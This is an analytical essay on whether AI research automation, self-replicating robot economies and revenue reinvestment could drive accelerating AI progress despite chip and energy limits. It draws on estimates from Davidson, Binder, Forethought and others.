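The estimates also measure only the effect of adding workers and leave out the effect of having better ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The median answer was six times. That is already above the ceiling for a ρ of −0.4 with equal weights, even without any superhuman researchers. The answers are only guesses, but the researchers were at least comparing colleagues they knew.

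His strongest reply is that chips are only a means of running experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs to research then grow, and the ceiling rises with them. The sceptics answer that only experiments close to the size of the leading models count. Better algorithms don't allow more of these experiments if companies use the same gains to make the leading models more powerful, as Whitfill and Wu assume they do.

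Davidson responds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection. However, AI companies were hiring rapidly over the same period, and part of the measured progress may have come from the bigger training runs.

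AI workers could also get more out of each experiment. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers suggested removing subtle bugs, stopping experiments early and favouring improvements that need no large experiments, such as better software around the model. They still expected the time experiments take to limit the pace of progress. In Jaffe and Sherburn's trial, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing power the experts did, which is direct evidence for this kind of saving. But each attempt used a single chip, and nobody has published a similar test with experiments of near-frontier size.

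Davidson adds that AI needs only one route to better AI that isn't limited by a shortage of chips. He considers a maximum research speed-up below 10 times implausible and one below 30 rather doubtful, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This is the weakest part of his case, because he derives ρ from his judgement of the maximum speed-up, which is the point in dispute. He also expects the choice of ρ within that range to matter little in the early stages, but with 1,000 times the labour, research goes 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if it is 0.

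Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, raises a separate problem that more chips might not solve. The production function assumes that doubling both labour and computing power doubles research effort. This is reasonable for manufacturing, where the owners can build a second identical factory, but doing the same research twice only produces the same idea again. A company that doubled its AI staff and chips would still have to divide the work into different pieces and combine the results.

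### Gains that need bigger training runs

A shortage of chips could also stop the loop later. A company might find a better algorithm with little computing power but still need a huge training run to benefit from it.

An earlier study had found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without various improvements and measured how much each one reduced the computing power needed. Most of the improvements reduced it by less than half. Going from the older LSTM design to a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it 7.9-fold, compared with 21.7-fold if the separate gains had multiplied. Adding published estimates for other improvements,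 including better data, still left the total below 100-fold.

The rest of the gain seems to depend on scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a higher level, which took more computing power to reach. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to 2023 training budgets.

| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold |
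| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| All the other changes included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two changes account for 88 per cent of the total, measured in doublings. Both save more as training runs grow. For small training runs, all the progress since 2012 might amount to only about a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in chips over a decade.

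As a result, algorithms can appear to improve when nobody has invented anything. Suppose a company trains a bigger model every year using the same Transformer design, with one extra feature that always halves the computing power it needs. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency would rise by about 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM. It would stay twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer throughout. If the training runs stopped getting bigger, the growth measured against the LSTM would stop.

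These results also weaken Davidson's suggestion that AI could rely on smaller experiments. Someone comparing the Transformer and the LSTM only in tiny training runs would have seen that the Transformer was a useful improvement, but would have had little sign of how important it would become. Small experiments might even lead researchers to reject an algorithm that does worse than its rivals at small sizes but better at large ones.

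The evidence is fairly thin, though. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the comparison with 2023 relies on extrapolating the LSTM trend across a roughly 100,000-fold increase in computing power. Better-tuned LSTMs might have kept up for longer. The experiments didn't test the effect of training data, and they left out reasoning and other improvements made after the main training run.

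Epoch AI's Anson Ho considers these gaps important because capabilities kept improving in the year before February 2026, even though the computing power used for training grew little. Ho thinks better data explains that more easily than inventions whose benefits depend on size. AI workers might therefore keep the loop going by producing better data and training tasks, although the benefits of good data could also depend on size.

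### Better algorithms on the same chips

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme example to show how the loop could stall. Efficiency normally multiplies training computing, so doubling either one has the same effect. In their example, capability is instead

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is the computing power used for training, and min(A, T) is whichever is smaller.

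| A | T | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 40,000 |

Better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 100. After that, even a 10,000-fold improvement changes nothing, so no amount of AI research can break the plateau. Doubling the computing power used for training then quadruples capability, because the company can use more of what its researchers have already discovered. Without the better algorithms, capability would only have doubled, though someone who saw only the jump might attribute all of it to the chips.

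Cunningham and colleagues also give the best reason to doubt that AI research works like this. Companies may have found algorithms that suit huge training runs because they expected to have them, which would be an example of what economists call directed technical change. They had little reason to look for methods that would help only on chips they couldn't get, and no way to test them. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have good reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academics already do.

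Ho agrees that such methods may exist but suspects they are hard to find, since otherwise people would probably have found them by now. That argument is weaker if the research staff is thousands of times larger, or if, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, the leading companies have had little reason to look.

The two sides disagree less in their forecasts than in their arguments. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could multiply effective training computing by 100,000 within a year. Ho, who leans towards strong bottlenecks, gives about 15 per cent for nearly the same event, a 100,000-fold gain from software progress in a year. Both forecasts are for much more progress than ending a plateau would require. A laboratory that had been stuck for years would notice a tenfold gain, and most of the disputed ceilings would allow at least that much if the plateau came from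 a shortage of research effort.

### Trials that could settle it

Ho proposes repeating the tests of individual inventions with much larger training runs to see whether the Transformer's growing advantage is typical. Ho also wants to study how software progress changes when researchers are short of computing power, and to measure progress made after the main training run, for which public data are scarce.

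The most direct way to test the production function would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials, but Cunningham and colleagues still listed evidence of this kind as missing in September 2026. They suggest making a trial cheaper by using AI workers as the extra labour, or otherwise using the survey that asks managers about doubling staff or chips.

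A survey question about doubling labour could hardly distinguish a ρ of 0 from a ρ of −0.2, since the answers would differ by about 1 per cent. A question about a tenfold increase would be much more informative. With equal weights, teams given ten times the labour would work 3.2 times as fast if ρ is 0, 2.8 times if it is −0.2 and 1.8 times if it is −1. A company could get the same information by cutting some teams' chips to a tenth without changing their staff. Those teams would work at 32, 28 or 18 per cent of their original speed, respectively.

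Trials so far have answered narrower questions. The spending figures in METR's speedrun trial combine the cost of running the agents with the cost of their experiments, so we can't tell from them how well one replaces the other. Jaffe and Sherburn held the chips fixed, but they varied the quality of the researchers rather than the number. A laboratory could combine the two approaches by having one copy of a model, then ten, then a hundred work on the same problem, with the same chips each time. If a hundred copies did barely better than ten, with plenty of good ideas still untested, a shortage of chips would be the likely cause. Repeating the trial with ten times the chips would confirm it.

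## Calculate how fast machines could build more machines

If AI research stalls because laboratories can't get enough chips, better software may not be enough to restart it. More chips require more chip factories, and those need machinery, buildings and electricity. People build all of this today, so the size of the workforce limits how fast chip production can grow. An economy run by AI and robots could build more workers as well as more factories, so each round of building would increase how much it could build in the next.

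Machines can't build more machines on their own until AI is capable enough to run the process. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, but he thinks current systems are not close to that. If AI levelled off below this point, factories would still need people, and something other than self-replication would have to end the plateau.

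AI might also help people produce more before robots take over the work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* guesses that AI guidance could double manual workers' productivity, better planning could triple firms' productivity, and office workers who moved into manual jobs could double the manual workforce. Together these would raise output about tenfold, or a little over three doublings. That could relieve a shortage of chips without any robots, but this gain could happen only once.

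### What has to copy itself

Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that a factory system is self-replicating if it makes and assembles all its own parts, even if none of its machines could replicate alone.

The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build robots. Its first "unmanned" robot factory started work in 1981, lost money and eventually closed. In a later plant, which opened in 1998, a two-armed robot assembles smaller robots using a vision sensor and six force sensors. Freitas and Merkle call these robots effectively self-replicating, "given parts". That condition excludes most of the work of making a robot, such as mining the ore, making the steel and manufacturing the motors and chips. Von Neumann's machine had the same advantage, since it floated in a reservoir of ready-made parts.

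Engineers use "closure" to mean how completely a system can supply its own needs. In 1980 a NASA study looked at a self-replicating factory on the Moon, where gaps in closure are expensive because anything the factory can't make has to come from Earth by rocket. A system can also lack closure in control. Freitas and Merkle give the example of a factory that contains every tool needed to build a second one but still needs human operators. AI would fill that gap, but it wouldn't by itself fill a gap in materials or parts.

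In 1995 Raj Reddy, who headed the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, listed "95% self-replicating systems" among challenges that technology could meet within twenty years. The 5 per cent that such a system cannot make itself can determine how fast it grows.

### How one imported part caps growth

Suppose a lunar factory weighs 100 tonnes and can build a copy of itself every year, except for its chips, which come from Earth. Rockets deliver 80 tonnes of chips a year, and nobody stockpiles the leftover chips. The table shows the number of factories if chips make up 0, 1 or 5 per cent of each factory's weight.

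| Year | No imports | 1% imported | 5% imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 48 |
| 7 | 128 | 128 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 208 | 80 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 368 | 112 |

For the first five years, the imports don't limit growth. After that, the number of factories can increase by only 16 a year because each needs 5 tonnes of chips, so growth changes from exponential to linear. Cutting the imported share from 5 per cent to 1 per cent delays this by about two doublings.

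If deliveries grow, the factories eventually grow at the same rate. On Earth, robot production might be able to double every year while the output of chips for robots rose by 20 per cent. If chip makers could at first supply chips for eight times as many robots as were being built, chips would run short after about four years. From then on, robot production would double every 3.8 years. For production to grow faster, the robots would have to build chip factories too.

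Human labour can also be the missing part. Binder considers an economy in which people still have to do one task in 20. He argues that production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. The loop could therefore double production a little over four times, if people can learn the work that is hardest to automate.

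### The von Neumann growth rate

An economy that supplies all its own inputs can grow only as fast as its capital can reproduce. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest such an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests all its output.

In a made-up economy, a machine shop worth $1 million produces $1 million of new equipment a year and needs a $500,000 power station to run it. Together they are worth $1.5 million and add $1 million of capital a year, or 67 per cent. If a tenth of the capital wears out each year, the economy grows at 57 per cent a year, compounded continuously, and doubles in about 15 months. If power stations cost twice as much, growth would fall to 40 per cent and doubling would take 21 months, even though the machine shops were as productive as before.

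A real economy has hundreds of industries, and the same balance must hold for what each one makes:

output = goods used up in production + replacements for worn-out capital + g × capital made of that good

Only one mix of industries satisfies this for every good at the same growth rate, g. In the example, two-thirds of the capital is machine shops and one-third is power stations. Solving an eigenvalue problem gives both the mix and the rate.

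*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates how fast machines could build more machines in the United States. It uses government tables from 2017 that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and data on how much equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out. Binder assumes that AI and robots do all the work but that technology otherwise stays the same. If their labour were free and plants ran around the clock except for maintenance, the economy could grow at a rate of 0.85 a year.

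He then adds the cost of the robots and the computing. A robot that costs $30,000 and works almost nonstop does about $260,000 of work a year at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. One server with eight AI chips can replace more than a hundred workers, on a central estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. Including these costs lowers the growth rate to 0.788 a year. With continuous growth at that rate, the economy would double in 10.6 months and be 2.2 times as large after a year.

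In this economy, machinery would rise from 1.1 per cent of output today to 17 per cent, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent. Robot manufacturing would account for only 1.4 per cent and data centres for 0.5 per cent. Most of the effort would go into metal, buildings and machine tools, so cheaper robots would barely speed up its growth.

### What would slow it down

The next table starts from the central result and changes one assumption at a time.

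| Change | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 10.6 months |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Mines and wells need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Mines and wells need ten times as much capital | 0.32 | 26 months |
| All electric, with nuclear power | 0.50 | 17 months |
| All electric, with solar power and four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |
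| Buildings wait six months to be useful, equipment five weeks | 0.66 | 13 months |
| Buildings wait two years, equipment six months | 0.46 | 18 months |

None of these changes brings growth close to the few per cent a year of a modern economy. But the tenfold test of computing costs may not be severe enough. Published estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain span a factor of 10,000, so if the central figure is in the middle, the top of the range is a hundred times higher. Binder's calculation leaves out continued progress in AI efficiency, which would reduce this problem.

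Ore depletion seems a minor issue. As miners turn to poorer deposits, Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much capital per tonne, and iron mines about 1.5 times as much. That would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Most of the reduction in the two mining rows comes from oil and gas. Building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's oil. There is enough coal to continue, but burning it would be catastrophic for the climate.

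Switching to clean electricity therefore slows growth more than the headline result suggests. Binder's combined estimate is 0.59 a year, a doubling every 14 months. It includes construction delays and represents both poorer ores and a cleaner grid by doubling mining capital. Doubling mining capital lowers growth only to 0.70, while the direct calculation for solar power gives 0.45. If delays slow the solar economy in the same proportion, it grows at about 0.38 a year and doubles every 22 months. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time rises to about three years. The 0.45 figure may itself be too high, because four hours of batteries won't power factories through the night.

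Construction delays matter more as growth speeds up, because capital tied up in a half-built factory could have been multiplying elsewhere. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains this with a one-industry economy, where the growth rate g satisfies

g = r × e^(−g × delay)

Here r is the growth rate without any delay, not the return to research. If r is 0.79 and the delay is one year, growth falls to 0.49. Making the factories ten times as productive would raise r to 7.9 but would raise growth only to 1.6. The delay works like the generation time in a software loop, because the next round can't start until construction finishes, however much each round produces.

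Binder also considers how known technology could make growth faster. A robot economy would not need offices, vehicle cabs or payroll departments. It could build less durable equipment, because at one doubling a year the economy would grow a billion-fold during the life of a thirty-year machine. It could also return to older methods that used more labour and less equipment. A 1947 steel mill needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne, which would be an advantage when labour is nearly free. With such changes, Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

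Binder is most confident about the gain from removing what only human workers need, which by itself raises growth to 0.88 if construction is as fast as in the best current projects. The other gains depend on rough guesses about how cheaply engineers could build each kind of equipment and how well old methods would combine with new ones. He also did not recalculate the effects of depletion for the redesigned economy. The estimate of about a year or two seems safer than the estimate of four to eight months.

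All these rates are upper limits. An anonymous note on the repost of Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objects that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The objection is fair, because the tables can show that steel mills and machine shops are productive enough for the economy to double in a year, but not that anyone would organise the economy to do so.

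### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow at the maximum rate. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the fastest route from the present mix of industries to the ideal one, without letting anyone's living standards fall.

Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important industries to double, since they are already large and need a lot of capital. If plants run around the clock and new capital is useful immediately, the first doubling of utilities takes 2.4 years, the second takes another 1.4 years and the third another 1.1 years. At today's working hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years.

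Construction delays and consumption slow the start. If the construction delay averages half a year and half of output is invested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, even with plants running around the clock, and the second takes 2.3 years. Breaking up existing buildings and machines for reuse would save a few months at most, because people still need most of them and houses are of little use in building factories.

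Binder's model assumes a planner who makes the best choice for every industry at every moment. Real investors would make mistakes, and the first automated building sites would probably be slow. But companies may have shifted a lot of production towards machinery and automation before AI can do every job, which would give the economy a head start.

How soon a laboratory gets more chips depends less on the total size of the economy than on what gets built first. Chip making is a small part of the economy, so it could in principle expand ahead of everything else. But chipmakers would have to compete for machine tools and builders with all the other investors who wanted to put robots to work.

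### Two quicker estimates

Forethought reached a similar doubling time by simpler methods. Its first estimate is based on 2022, when US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that pace, the capital would take about two years to produce its own value.

Forethought prints both figures in billions, which must be a mistake. Binder puts the fixed assets of the whole US economy at roughly $50 trillion, so $5.4 billion would give manufacturing about a ten-thousandth of them. The error doesn't affect the result, because the units cancel. (Forethought's summary also prints both of its formulas upside down, with yearly output divided by cost, although the worked examples are correct.)

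The two-year figure leaves out the cost of labour, which Forethought puts at very roughly half of the total. Forethought expects round-the-clock operation to offset that cost. Its estimate then falls to a year or less, mostly because it guesses that better management by AI would raise output another two to four times.

In its second estimate, Forethought calculates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's speed would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

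But that price assumes the robot's makers can spread the cost of their factory over many years. If they normally spread it over ten years and the robot population doubles in one, each robot carries ten times as much of the factory's cost. Forethought thinks this problem and the expense of building factories quickly would fade at a doubling time of about two years. It estimates a doubling time of one to two years, then halves that because it assumes human planning and design make up half of a robot's cost and AI would replace them.

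The three estimates of about a year are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting its first method, and all three estimates assume that AI can already do every job. Forethought also gives a longer estimate in its appendix, where it allows for real-world conditions and concludes that early doublings would probably take "a few years".

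At a constant level of technology, the growth rate stays constant. It rises only if robots get cheaper to make as people and AI gain experience. Forethought expects, based on cost records in other industries, that the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose the first doubling of the number of robots takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three such doublings. The first nine doublings would then take 63 months, and the next three would take about six weeks each.

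A rat population in good conditions also doubles in about six weeks, and a fruit fly population can double in days. Forethought uses these animals to suggest how fast complex machines might eventually replicate. They show that matter can organise itself that quickly, but rats and flies eat food that other organisms have already made. In that respect they are more like Fanuc's robots, which are supplied with finished parts, than like a robot economy, which would have to start with rock and sunlight.

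### How fast robots are multiplying now

The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, according to Forethought, so it is far from doubling in a year. Demand can make growth much faster, and the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years. But people built nearly all of these, so their growth shows how fast ordinary industry can expand rather than how fast machines can replicate.

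*When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) distinguishes robot production organised by people from robots reproducing themselves. It starts with a scenario in which people organise all the production and the number of humanoid robots grows from about 10,000 in 2025 to a billion in 2050. That is 16.6 doublings in 25 years, or one every 18 months on average. Rapid growth from such a small base therefore doesn't show that robots have begun to reproduce.

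Their model adds a second process, in which working androids help to make more androids. Whether this process can sustain itself depends on the ratio

P = androids made per android per year ÷ share of androids retired per year

If P is above 1, the android population can grow without ordinary manufacturing. For example, if each android does enough work to make 0.3 new ones a year and a fifth of all androids wear out each year, P is 1.5. The population then grows by 10 per cent a year and doubles in about seven years. A robot population can therefore sustain its own growth and still grow much more slowly than the one in Binder's economy.

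P can change as the population grows. A larger population might make each android more productive, for example by allowing more specialised factories, or less productive if materials run short. A population that starts below the threshold could cross it later if productivity rises with numbers. If P started at 0.5 and rose by about 10 per cent with every extra billion androids, ordinary manufacturing would have to supply nearly seven billion androids before they could sustain their own growth.

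Zaccone and colleagues project that with ordinary manufacturing alone, there would be about 4 billion androids in 2100, compared with 10.2 billion people. If androids also increased their own numbers by 4 per cent a year from 2050, they would match the number of people in about 2090. To do so by 2050, they would have to start replicating in 2035 at about 20 per cent a year, a scenario the researchers call a deliberately extreme test.

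These rates are far below Binder's, but they aren't evidence against his, because Zaccone and colleagues chose them for illustration. The path to 2050 is also a market forecast, whose timing comes from a scenario for the United States. The most useful part of the paper is the ratio, which companies could measure. If they recorded how much of the work in a robot factory its own robots did, and how long those robots lasted, outsiders could detect the start of replication long before it showed up in the totals.

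### Chip-making machines and solar panels

For AI, the strongest objection is that the economy might double without the supply of advanced chips doubling. Making these chips takes some of the most complicated machines in the world, which come from a few specialised suppliers with long supply chains of their own. A part can be cheap and still take years to produce in larger numbers, as the lunar factory shows, so chips could run short even though all electronics make up only 6.4 per cent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy.

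Binder's tables can't settle this because the model of the transition groups the economy into 71 industries, and so treats a dollar's worth of ordinary machinery as if it could do the job of a dollar's worth of chip-making equipment. If production of chip-making equipment could double only every three years, the supply of chips of a given type would eventually double at the same pace, however fast steel mills multiplied.

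There are reasonable replies. A new generation of chip-making machines may take decades to develop, but building more of the current ones requires no new invention. Many robots could also run on older chips, which are easier to make, leaving the advanced ones for data centres. And if chips were holding back an entire economy, chipmakers could outbid everyone else for engineers, robots and machine tools. I expect these replies to hold over ten years but not over two.

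Energy imposes another limit. A reader of Forethought's estimate objected that a solar-powered economy can't double faster than its panels repay the energy used to make them. Today's panels take about a year. If the economy used all its energy to make panels, it could grow at a rate of at most 1 a year, doubling every eight months. Binder calculates a growth rate of 0.45 a year for solar power, which would require 45 per cent of all energy to go into new panels. That is possible, but it would leave only 55 per cent for everything else.

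Another reader replied that the objection applies to current panels but not to the best possible technology, and mentioned duckweed, a plant that spreads quickly on sunlight alone. More ordinary improvements could help too. Manufacturers build panels to survive decades of weather, and much of the energy used to make them goes into protective glass and metal. In an economy that doubled every year, a thin panel that lasted only a few years could be a better investment.

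### How long the runway is

Energy would eventually limit even perfect replication on Earth. The number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the ceiling on energy use divided by present use. The world now uses about 18 trillion watts. Forethought puts the ceiling at 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or 10,000 trillion watts. That is about 560 times present use, which allows 9.1 doublings, or about nine years of growth at one doubling a year.

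The table compares this with other possible ceilings. It assumes that solar panels deliver 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, which is roughly what good panels could produce in a sunny place.

| Ceiling | Trillion watts | Multiple of present use | Doublings, or years at one a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat of 1 watt per square metre of the Earth's surface | 510 | 28 | 4.8 |
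| Solar panels on a tenth of all land | 600 | 33 | 5.1 |
| Solar panels on all land | 6,000 | 330 | 8.4 |
| 5% of sunlight | 10,000 | 560 | 9.1 |
| All sunlight | 200,000 | 11,000 | 13.4 |

Solar panels on all the world's land could not reach Forethought's ceiling, so reaching it would require panels at sea, much better panels or another source of energy. Nuclear power would save land but warm the planet more. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and a reactor adds new heat, while solar panels mostly collect energy that would have warmed the ground anyway. The limit in the first row is about a quarter of the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Reactors supplying 10,000 trillion watts would add 20 watts per square metre, about five times the effect of that doubling.

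A ceiling on energy use that is ten times as high adds only 3.3 doublings, so the time needed to reach it depends more on how long each doubling takes. If the first two doublings took 4.3 and 2.3 years, as in Binder's slower transition, and the rest took 14 months each, energy use would reach Forethought's ceiling after about 15 years. If the rest took 22 months each, it would take about 20 years.

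Robots could double more times than energy before reaching a limit, because they start from almost nothing. Forethought estimates that its energy ceiling would support 100 trillion humanoid robots if each used as little power as a human body. Reaching that number from 100,000 would take about 30 doublings. Forethought's middle estimate is that the last doublings would take only a few hours each, as experience makes each generation cheaper to build.

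But power stations, mines and steel mills are already numerous. They would double only about nine times before reaching the same ceiling, so their builders would gain much less experience. If their growth rate doubled with every three doublings in their number, it would rise eightfold, from one doubling a year to one every six or seven weeks. Forethought acknowledges that slower growth in other kinds of capital could slow the growth in robots.

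Computing power could also grow faster than total energy use for a while. If AI's share of the world's energy rose from 1 per cent to half, it would grow 50-fold, adding 5.6 doublings to the nine. More efficient chips would add more. Together, these doublings could multiply computing power tens of thousands of times, which should be enough to end any plateau caused only by a shortage of chips.

However, an industrial explosion might not seem fast to the people building AI. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, or 1.7 doublings, as chips have improved and companies have spent a larger share of their money on them. If the industrial economy doubled once a year, computing capacity would grow more slowly than that unless AI kept taking a larger share of the economy or chips kept improving. Physical replication could therefore restart AI progress after a chip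 shortage but leave it slower than before the plateau.

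## Check whether the expansion could be funded and permitted

Even if machines could build more machines, someone would have to pay for the first ones, and governments would have to allow them. Revenue from AI might help fund the first machines, since better AI earns more revenue, which buys the chips and training data that produce better AI.

### How money closes the loop

Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their model of AI research. The loop can run through a single company, which attracts more customers with each better AI model and spends the income on chips. It can also run through a whole economy, if AI raises total output and people invest part of the gain in computing. Extra economic activity also generates more data to train on.

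With money included, AI progress can feed itself through three channels. The strengths in the table are made up.

| Channel | What happens | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Better algorithms make AI more capable, and it finds still better algorithms | 0.6 |
| Training | More capable AI earns more, which pays for bigger training runs and more data | 0.2 |
| Research computing | Better algorithms make AI more capable, it earns more, and the money buys chips for experiments and AI workers | 0.3 |

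Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of the three channels add up to more than 1. The first channel is the core research loop. The strength of the second is how strongly output responds to capability, multiplied by how strongly capability responds to training compute and data. The strength of the third is the product of how strongly capability responds to efficiency, how strongly output responds to capability, and the return on extra research computing.

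None of the channels in the table reaches 1, but together they reach 1.1. In a simplified model, each strength is the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement produces in the next round. With the research channel alone, one unit leads to 0.6 more, then 0.36, and the total never exceeds 2.5. Adding the training channel raises that limit to 5. With all three channels, each round is 10 per cent bigger than the last, and the total has no limit until some strength falls. In reality the rounds differ in length, because earning money and building data centres take longer than changing an algorithm.

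The condition assumes that extra output increases investment in chips and data proportionately. It also assumes that neither the training channel nor the direct effect of existing algorithms on further discoveries is strong enough to cause acceleration alone. If either were, no sum would be needed.

Cunningham and colleagues leave estimating the money channels to future work, but their other figures allow a rough calculation. With the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported, their inputs put the research channel at 0.56. If the return to research is 1 and computing makes up two-thirds of research effort, the money channels add about 0.11 for every 1 per cent by which an extra point on the capability index raises a company's budget. The research and money channels together reach 1 if each extra point raises the budget by about 4 per cent.

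AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year. If it tripled over the 16 index points in the earlier calculation, each point came with 7 per cent more revenue. The total is then about 1.3, which would mean the loop is already accelerating. But the fourfold gain is probably too high, and using the more cautious 1.6-fold gain in research effort lowers the total to about 0.9. Some of the revenue would also have come without better AI, because customers find new uses for models they already have.

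The money channels look very weak for the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. If each index point raised total output by 0.1 per cent, the money channels would add only 0.01. An AI company can therefore have a strong loop while the economy has almost none, but only while AI companies keep taking a larger share of total spending.

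### When reinvestment feeds on itself

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) calculate how much work AI would have to take over for the economic loop to accelerate. That amount depends on whether the economy has increasing returns, meaning each dollar spent running AI eventually produces more than a dollar of output.

In a made-up economy, machines account for 40 per cent of production costs and people for 60 per cent. Doubling the machines multiplies output by 2^0.4, or about 1.3. Output grows more slowly than the stock of machines, so growth from investment alone fades. If AI takes over a quarter of the people's tasks, machines account for 55 per cent of costs, and doubling them multiplies output by 2^0.55, or about 1.5. If the machines also do research, and the resulting technology adds another 0.5 to the exponent, doubling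 them multiplies output by 2^1.05, or slightly more than two, so each round of investment can pay for a bigger one.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find in their main calculation that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13 per cent of the tasks that people now do in every sector, including research. They also find that 8 per cent would be enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because chip research has historically suffered much less from ideas getting harder to find. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work elsewhere, the model reaches a singularity within six years.

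The 13 per cent threshold is surprisingly low, and it depends on the strong assumption that plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work, so the tasks that only people can do never hold back the rest. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks matter in reality. They find that explosive growth can still happen if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but that is much harder than automating 13 per cent once. They also note that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach the singularity.

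Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that each of three loops could sustain acceleration without the others at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These chances aren't independent, since all three loops start from automated AI research. If they were, the chance that at least one loop would work would be 96.5 per cent. Chip production has the best odds but also needs the most money up front.

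### Human population as a test case

Human history contains one long example of a self-replicating workforce that produced its own improvements. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer studied population over the last million years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* summarises his main finding that the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to the number of people alive. More people had more ideas, including better ways to farm, which fed more people, who had still more ideas.

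This pattern corresponds to a growth exponent of 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. For example, if a population of 200 million starts out growing at 0.1 per cent a year and follows the pattern exactly, it doubles in 500 years, then again in 250, then again in 125. It passes 3 billion after about 930 years, by then growing at 1.5 per cent a year, and would become infinite after 1,000 years.

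Population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, when there were a little over 3 billion people. There are now more than 8 billion. Under Kremer's pattern, the population would be growing at over 4 per cent a year, but it is growing at less than 1 per cent. The loop broke because people began to have fewer children as they became richer, not because food or ideas ran out. As a result, better technology raised incomes instead of population.

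AI labour might restore the missing link. If an extra AI worker earns a company more than it costs, the company has a reason to run another, and its higher income gives it the money to do so. A new AI worker also doesn't take twenty years to grow up. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) describes this as a new loop in which ideas lead to AI systems, which then produce more ideas. Tom Davidson proposed this loop in 2021. He estimated a more than 30 per cent chance that human-level AI would arrive in time for economic growth to reach 30 per cent a year by 2100.

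The history is good evidence that a growing workforce can accelerate technology for a very long time, but weaker evidence that AI would do the same. Estimates of ancient populations are very uncertain, and there is only one human history to study. People could also do all the work needed to raise more people, from growing food to teaching children, while AI can't yet do all the work needed to produce more AI. And each new person brought different experiences, while copies of a model tend to have the same ideas.

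The expansion could also lose funding if the owners of AI spent their profits on something other than more AI, much as the human loop ended when families used their gains for something other than having more children. Shareholders may want dividends, and voters may want some of the money spent on hospitals. Competition would encourage reinvestment, because a company that reinvested less would fall behind its rivals.

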